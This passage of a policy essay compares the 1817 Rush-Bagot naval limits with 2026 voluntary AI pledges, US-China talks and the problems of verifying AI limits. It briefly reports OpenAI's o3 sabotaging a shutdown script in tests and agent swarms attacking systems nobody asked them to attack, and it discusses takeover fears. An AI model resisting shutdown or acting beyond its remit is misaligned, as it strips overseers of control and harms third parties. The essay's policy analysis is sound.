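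McManus's version is also hard to test. He counts periods of compliance as evidence that the norms were strong, but he treats several departures from the limit as "modernization", including the Michigan, which was nearly six times the permitted size. This makes it difficult to say what would count as evidence against the norms.

J. Graham Parsons, an American member of the joint defence board, suggested a stricter standard in a remark that McManus quotes. He said the two countries had worked on the basis that departing from the agreement's terms by mutual consent kept its spirit. Britain did not meet this standard in 1838, when Fox explained its steamers after the fact instead of asking permission. The Michigan and the Nashville did not meet it either. The exchanges of notes between 1939 and 1946 did, as did the consultation of 2003. The habit of asking first therefore seems to have taken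 hold in the twentieth century, after the threat of war had gone. By 1940 the two countries were planning their defence together, so the habit may have come from their alliance.

In one passage McManus gives a different reason for the agreement's survival. He suggests that some remaining suspicion was its "survival mechanism", since Canada was so much weaker than the United States and still had a use for a limit on warships. If the two countries had trusted each other completely, as Macdonnell thought they did in 1945, they could have given up the agreement.

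### A text that two governments could reread

The form of the agreement made it easy to adapt. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that states choose informal agreements to avoid ratification, settle matters quickly and keep the freedom to change the terms later. A treaty also stakes a country's reputation more publicly than an informal promise, whose status is more ambiguous. Consistent with this argument, the two governments found it easier to change the limit by letter than by treaty. An attempt to write a replacement in the 1920s failed, while the four exchanges of notes that began in 1939 went through without a Senate vote.

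The agreement's text was short but clear. President Cleveland refused in 1895 to read an exception into the ban on building, and the State Department obtained one in 1939 only because Canada agreed to it. Brevity also helped the agreement last because the notes dealt with one subject, so neither government had to accept terms it disliked on fishing or tariffs to keep the naval limit.

Informality also makes an agreement easier to leave. Lipson includes renunciation among the freedoms that governments want to keep, and in 1864 one letter was enough to begin withdrawal from Rush-Bagot. The Reciprocity Treaty was more formal and did not survive the quarrels of the same winter, but Canada could not address the complaints against it as easily as those against Rush-Bagot. It is therefore hard to tell from this comparison whether formality helps or harms an agreement.

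The Rush-Bagot Agreement also eventually became well known, and politicians in both countries held it up as an example to the world. According to History News Network, Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, cited it to the Senate in 1963 in support of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned most nuclear tests. This fame gave both governments a reason to keep the agreement that was unrelated to ships, since ending it would have looked like an act of hostility towards an ally. After the notes of 1946, neither navy had much to gain from ending it.

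## What can informal limits on AI learn from it?

The limits that companies and governments have placed on artificial intelligence (AI) by late 2026 are much like the notes of 1817, consisting of statements, pledges and one short accord that no court enforces. But Britain and the United States were limiting warships that neither much wanted, on waters that were losing their military value. AI companies, by contrast, are competing to build systems that they and their governments want more every year.

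People who look to history for help with AI usually study the arms control of the past century. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, drew lessons from agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls, including cases where countries broke them. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, go back only to the 1940s. No one seems to have applied the Rush-Bagot Agreement to AI before.

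### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Five of the companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), build advanced AI models, and the sixth, Nvidia, sells chips that many developers use. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, including a page for signatures, with four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor. A committee of the company's board should receive reports from all three and make sure that problems get fixed.

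The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The signatories had no deadlines until 3 December, when their representatives met with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that resulted. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies only "aim to" have a board committee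 review their compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Unlike the 1817 notes, which capped the number, size and guns of each side's ships, the accord sets no caps, so a company that keeps every promise in it can still train a model of any size as fast as it likes. In this respect the accord is closer to the notes of 1946, which let either navy station training ships on the lakes if it first reported them to the other country. Under the accord, each company reports to its own board instead.

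The US government may learn more about the most advanced AI models than the public or rival companies do. A voluntary framework supporting an executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for federal review of these models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. In 1816, by contrast, Congress printed 500 copies of its register of warships, and the British minister could read one.

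In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause AI development. The Next Web reported in November that critics of the company had cited that decision in a public statement. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the whole industry had to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI was increasingly doing the work of building the next generation of AI, and this recursive self-improvement might outrun people's ability to control the results. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

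Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first of these on its own.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pace of development generally. He still rejected a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, gives the figures, partly from Reuters. The proposed law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to work on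 its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to impose. That is roughly what the prisoner's dilemma would predict. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, so it will accept a shorter wait than it would if everyone had to wait.

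| Arrangement | Who is bound | What it restrains | Who receives the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies | Nothing about size or speed; it calls for monitoring and audits | The president and the public |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay | Anthropic | Use of a new model to improve the next; start of the next training run | The public |
| Proposed 60- to 90-day wait | Companies under US law, if Congress passes it | Use of a new model to improve the next | The US government |
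| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Nothing | Each other |

None of these is yet a mutual restraint like the one Bagot and Rush agreed to. In 1817 each government gave up ships because the other did, and each could leave if the other cheated. The accord's six signatories made the same promises at the same time, but they made them to the White House. Neither Mascellino nor Basu describes a term releasing one company if another broke its word. Anthropic's wait requires nothing of its competitors, so it gives them no reason to wait too, except through what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies copy responsible practices to win staff and customers. The proposed law would bind rivals together, but only those subject to American law.

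Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, accepts Amodei's warning that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow. Limits suit whoever is ahead when they take effect. In 1816 Monroe met a similar suspicion by offering to freeze both fleets while Britain was stronger on Lake Ontario, the lake that mattered most. An AI company that is ahead would need to make a comparable concession or accept a referee it did not choose.

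### Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September 2026 but reached no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did agree to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

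The United States and China announced the result in separate texts, as Bagot and Rush had done, but matched the wording less carefully. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House described a "Super Intelligence" dialogue that would next meet by November, while the Chinese State Council described an AI dialogue that would next meet in November. The quoted passages do not define an incident. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, contains the same two commitments and nothing about limits.

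US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a US-China dialogue on AI had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. There is little sign of an arms control agreement, according to a Hoover Institution essay, which describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, limited only by money and physical supply.

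A communication channel has some value even without an agreed limit. In 1816 the American complaints about searches off Malden seem to have helped the talks, because British ministers answered them. Kelly and colleagues make a similar point in their full title, that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Amodei also praised the channel, while insisting that the United States keep the export controls that stop China from buying the best chips.

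### Warships and training runs

The agreement's authors had advantages that anyone writing a limit on AI would lack.

| | The lakes after 1817 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a limit could count | Vessels, tons, guns | Chips, electricity, computation used in training |
| What an outsider could see | Hulls on the stocks for months | Data centres, but not the work they do |
| Time to exceed the limit | Weeks or months for a new ship | Possibly no building at all |
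| Parties | Two governments | Two leading governments and many companies |
| Value given up | Little, and both saved money | Part of the companies' main business |
| Importance over time | Fell | Rising |

In AI, the nearest equivalent to tons burden is the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers create a model in a training run, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights. An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal on security policy, uses as its test case an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Officials could write down such a threshold as easily as Monroe wrote "one hundred tons".

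A cap on training computation might also go out of date as quickly as the agreement's 100-ton limit, which made little sense once ships had engines and which both navies had outgrown by the 1840s. Computation is already a loose measure of what a model can do. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, recall that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which could compete with leading American systems on many tasks. DeepSeek had reportedly spent under $6 million on training it. Dodge and Hochberg think R1 almost certainly learned from the output of Western models. If so, a cap on the size of training runs would not have stopped one side from copying much of what the other had paid for.

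Counting also doesn't show how something is used. A gun on a schooner had one purpose, but Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same AI model can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing campaign to steal passwords. The owner's equipment is the same for both. Wan and colleagues open with another problem of use, an American missile that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, killing 168 people according to Iranian authorities. The missile did not malfunction, and the likely cause was a targeting error. A limit on the number of weapons would not have prevented that error.

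From the 1830s, merchant steamers on the lakes could be turned to military use, a problem the agreement never solved. Almost all advanced AI raises the same problem, because it is a commercial product that its owner can turn to military use with little or no change.

Visibility is an even bigger problem, because AI capabilities are harder to observe than warships. In 1814 Chauncey, the American commodore, knew about the British warship St Lawrence months before her launch and got her size roughly right. The world learned what Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos Preview could do on 7 April 2026, because Anthropic announced it. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A rival government watching Anthropic's data centres from outside could not have known this. The detection lag would have lasted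 until the company announced the model's capabilities or a spy or leak revealed them.

Breaking the naval limits on the lakes would have taken a shipyard's labour, even if Adam Brown could launch a brig in nineteen days. A company might be able to break a limit on AI training or use just by deciding to, because it would already own the chips. Anthropic, for example, could end its six-week delay at any time by starting the run.

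The model of restraint between Britain and the United States also rested on the assumption that a cheat's advantage ended when the other side responded, as it did when command of Lake Ontario passed back and forth. In AI this assumption may fail, because a company or country that got far enough ahead could use its models to widen the gap. If the advantage never ended, the detection lag would in effect be infinite, and no threat of a later response would deter a cheat. According to the War on the Rocks article, an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. Both sides in the lake talks met this condition, since any fleet they built out of green timber would rot within about fifteen years.

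Two governments made the lake agreement, and either could tell who had broken it. An AI limit would need more parties. The accord's six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Each added party lowers the odds that everyone complies. If each party independently had a hypothetical 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise in a given year, two parties would both keep it about 90 per cent of the time, but six would all keep it only about 74 per cent of the time. Real companies would not decide independently, because they would watch each other, and one breach would make the next more likely.

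Third parties also gave governments reasons to exceed or abandon the limit on the lakes. Patriot raiders did so in 1838 and Confederates in 1864, though neither group had any say in the agreement. AI gives outsiders better tools. Dodge and Hochberg cite a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's own coding tool to try to break into the systems of about thirty organisations. In this case, the outsiders worked for a government that would have to sign any AI agreement.

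Financial incentives also work against limits on AI. The 1817 limit saved both governments the cost of a fleet, whereas an AI company that gives up some speed gives up part of what its investors are paying for. Karpf notes that Anthropic has told investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion, and Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. However, the 1817 notes did not restrict merchant shipping, and the narrowest AI proposals similarly leave room for commerce. Amodei's wait applies only to using a new model to improve the next one, and need not stop the company from selling the model in the meantime. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not think the wait would ruin the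 company.

The Rush-Bagot Agreement became easier to keep over time, because railways, canals and settled borders made warships on the lakes less useful each year. Dodge and Hochberg believe that no country will be a great power without its own advanced AI. Amodei wants to limit AI for nearly the opposite reason, but agrees that its importance is growing fast. If they are right, the temptation to break a limit on AI will grow each year, and a limit that held in its first year could fail in its third.

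### What monitoring gives away

Adding inspections when visibility is poor often fails, for reasons the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have explained. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023), an early survey of the subject, quotes them on the "trade-off involved in monitoring". Each side needs to see enough of the other's arms to be sure the other is keeping the agreement, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in an arms race or a war. A government may therefore refuse an agreement it would gladly keep, because it fears the inspections more than the weapons.

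The condition for restraint on the lakes, d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), can show how this works. Suppose that a government that keeps the limit also loses secrets through monitoring, at a cost of e in every period. Its payoff falls from R to R − e, and the condition becomes

d^k ≥ (T − R + e)/(T − P).

Solving for e gives the largest loss of secrets that the agreement can survive:

e ≤ d^k × (T − P) − (T − R).

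With the same illustrative payoffs as for the lakes (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9), the results are:

| Detection lag, in periods | Largest tolerable loss of secrets per period |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.13 |
| 8 | None: the agreement fails even if monitoring reveals nothing |

More intrusive monitoring shortens the lag, which raises the loss a government can tolerate, but it also raises the actual loss. An agreement is possible only if the actual loss is below the tolerable loss at some level of monitoring. If inspections cause a loss greater than R − P, here 2, no agreement is possible even with instant detection, because both sides would do better in an open race.

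The trade-off between verification and secrecy was mild on the lakes. When the two sides exchanged lists in 1816, each learned which of the other's ships were unfit for service. That was a little awkward, but seeing a hull did not help a foreign officer copy or sink it. In AI, the evidence of compliance and the valuable secret may be the same thing. An inspector might need to examine the code, data or weights to confirm what a training run is producing, and anyone who copied the weights would have the model.

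The War on the Rocks article argues that the problem is worse than a single trade-off, because solving one verification problem aggravates another. Under the agreement to declare large training runs, China might doubt an American declaration and ask for better evidence. That evidence would reveal more about American methods, so the United States would try to restrict what inspectors saw, which would leave some uncertainty. AI tools for analysing the evidence would find violations more reliably, but they would also help each side infer things about the other that were unrelated to compliance. Domestic opponents could then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance, and the cycle would begin again.

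Congress faced a small version of this problem in 1840, when it could not tell from the army's counts of British steamers whether Britain was within the limit, and the alarm soon returned. The United States could inquire further at almost no risk to either country, whereas an AI inspector's second visit might be more dangerous to the host than the first.

A trusted go-between can ease the problem by inspecting the secret and reporting only the conclusion. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside specialists such as the testing organisation METR, who would work inside a company with an employee's access, check that it kept its safety promises and report incidents. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment about pace, and compares the evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The arrangement could work among American companies, which share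 courts and can sue an evaluator who sells their secrets. Finding an evaluator whom both Washington and Beijing would admit to their most advanced laboratories would be much harder.

### The case against AI arms control

In July 2026, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argued that the United States should refuse AI arms control altogether. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They consider it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapon. They argue that arms control counts and caps objects, whereas AI is a general capability that depends on computing time, model weights, skilled people and electricity, and they think inspectors cannot check or limit any of these.

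Dodge and Hochberg also argue that an agreement would bind only one side. American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. Because China is behind in both models and chips, anything that slowed everyone would help it catch up. They cite Germany, which openly broke the Treaty of Versailles without being stopped, and the Soviet Union, which broke arms treaties while American institutions kept the United States from cheating. They also cite Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, because some of its technology and trained staff ended up in nuclear weapons programmes. They therefore want the United States to deny its adversaries chips, the machines that make them, cloud computing and talent, and to move as quickly as possible itself.

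The Rush-Bagot record supports parts of this case. Britain and the United States also broke their limit openly, and the agreement survived mainly because the breaches mattered less over time. If Washington had valued Canada in 1880 as much as Washington and Beijing now value advanced AI, nobody would have relied on four small schooners.

The record gives less support to the point about domestic law. Congress had tied the money for the USS Michigan to the treaty with Britain, and the navy built the ship far over the limit anyway. President Cleveland did hold his government to the text in 1895, but the contracts involved mattered to only a few shipyards. American institutions have kept promises more reliably when little was at stake, and much more would be at stake in an AI treaty.

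Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, keeping chips from China, also needs much of the visibility that they say arms control lacks. Officials must know where the chips go, who uses them and for what. They acknowledge that the controls already leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations trying to reach such chips through cloud services. Officials who could close those routes would also have a good start on verifying a limit on large training runs. If they cannot close the routes, both denying China chips and the treaty fail. Cooperation also makes some of this work easier, because a government that has agreed to a limit may have reason to declare what it would otherwise hide.

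Other writers dispute this conclusion. Lamberth and Scharre accept that states resist monitoring, and that trust is hard to build in peacetime and harder in war. But they find that states have sometimes limited weapons successfully even while fighting each other, and they draw lessons from both the successes and the failures. Amodei wants to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping the export controls. That would avoid the mistake of Atoms for Peace, since an agreement on pace need not involve sharing technology, and the Rush-Bagot Agreement involved none.

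The main disagreement is about where the danger comes from. If it comes mostly from a hostile government with better AI, slowing down is foolish unless the other side verifiably slows as well. If it comes partly from the systems themselves, both rivals stand to gain from extra time, as Britain and the United States both stood to gain from not building ships like the St Lawrence. Dodge and Hochberg give evidence of this second danger. In tests they describe, in 79 of 100 runs OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, and it did so in 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that such systems are developing "a mind of their own", but still recommend going faster.

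Amodei takes the danger seriously but is confident that careful choices can make it very small. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Amodei's confidence matters for any comparison with 1817, because two governments will accept a modest limit if they think it is enough. Someone who thought the risk much larger would expect both the 14-day wait and the proposed 90 days to make little difference.

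### Which parts could transfer

The notes of 1817 rested on a numerical cap, which looks like the hardest feature to apply to AI. Some of the arrangements around the cap are less specific to ships.

In August 1816 Monroe and Bagot froze both lake fleets while London considered a permanent limit, then exchanged lists of their vessels over the following months. A similar freeze could suit AI, because negotiations over a fast-moving technology otherwise give each party a reason to hurry before the rules arrive. Companies or governments might agree, for a few months, to start no training run larger than their largest finished one, and to declare what that was. The lists of 1816 worked because each side could check them against what it saw. AI declarations would need some outside check, perhaps against chip purchases and electricity use, and would still miss a cheap run like DeepSeek's.

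A freeze among companies also needs a government to take part, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal difficulties, as Amodei notes. The administration's task force, which has already brought the six signatories together to set dates, could host talks on one. Anthropic's own delay runs until January, when the accord's minimum standards fall due. For that short period, its rivals could match the delay with less competitive disadvantage than usual, since one of the leading companies has already stopped.

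Henry Fox's note of 1838, which admitted and explained Britain's extra steamers, is one model for handling emergencies. It kept Washington calm for nearly three years, but Fox set no date for withdrawing the steamers, so they stayed and the Americans built the Michigan. An AI limit will also need exceptions, since a company might have to use a new model at once to deal with security flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The company's notice should state the exception, its purpose and the day it will lapse unless the other parties agree to renew it. Washington and Beijing could send such notices through the incident channel, which would keep it in use between crises.

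Advance notification, the rule of 1946, is easier to introduce than a cap because each side tells the other its plans but doesn't have to stop. Announcing that a large training run will begin next month reveals some information about strategy, but far less than access to the weights would, so it fits well within Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. On the lakes, however, notification came after more than a century of declining tension, and it loosened the old limit: Canada lost the say it had held since Taft's time over American training ships. Rivals who began with notification would be building confidence for a later limit, and would have to avoid treating the reports as the limit itself.

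The notice period may be the most useful feature for informal AI limits, and the easiest to adopt. A company can abandon a voluntary pledge on the day it announces the change. It could instead promise to weaken a safety commitment only after, say, ninety days' public notice. Because the notice is public, no inspector has to see any secrets, and a company can adopt the rule alone. The six companies could also add it to their accord. Neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions a procedure for leaving.

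The right notice period depends on how fast the parties can build. Six months was about as long as a shipyard on the lakes needed to build a very large warship. Amodei feared in September that a swarm of misbehaving agents might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. On that timetable, a six-month notice period could outlast the situation it was meant for, and two or three months would be more realistic.

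A notice period helps only if the other side can use the time to address the complaint. In the winter of 1864 Canada could remedy Seward's complaint about raiders, but not the American complaints about the trade treaty. If an AI company gave notice because a competitor had no outside evaluators, the competitor could fix that within weeks. If it gave notice because the competitor was ahead, no reply could satisfy it. Parties also have to give notice instead of quietly breaching the agreement. Britain did not do this in 1838 or 1866, when the notice period was too slow for the emergency, so a limit on AI would need a dated exception for urgent cases and a notice period for everything else.
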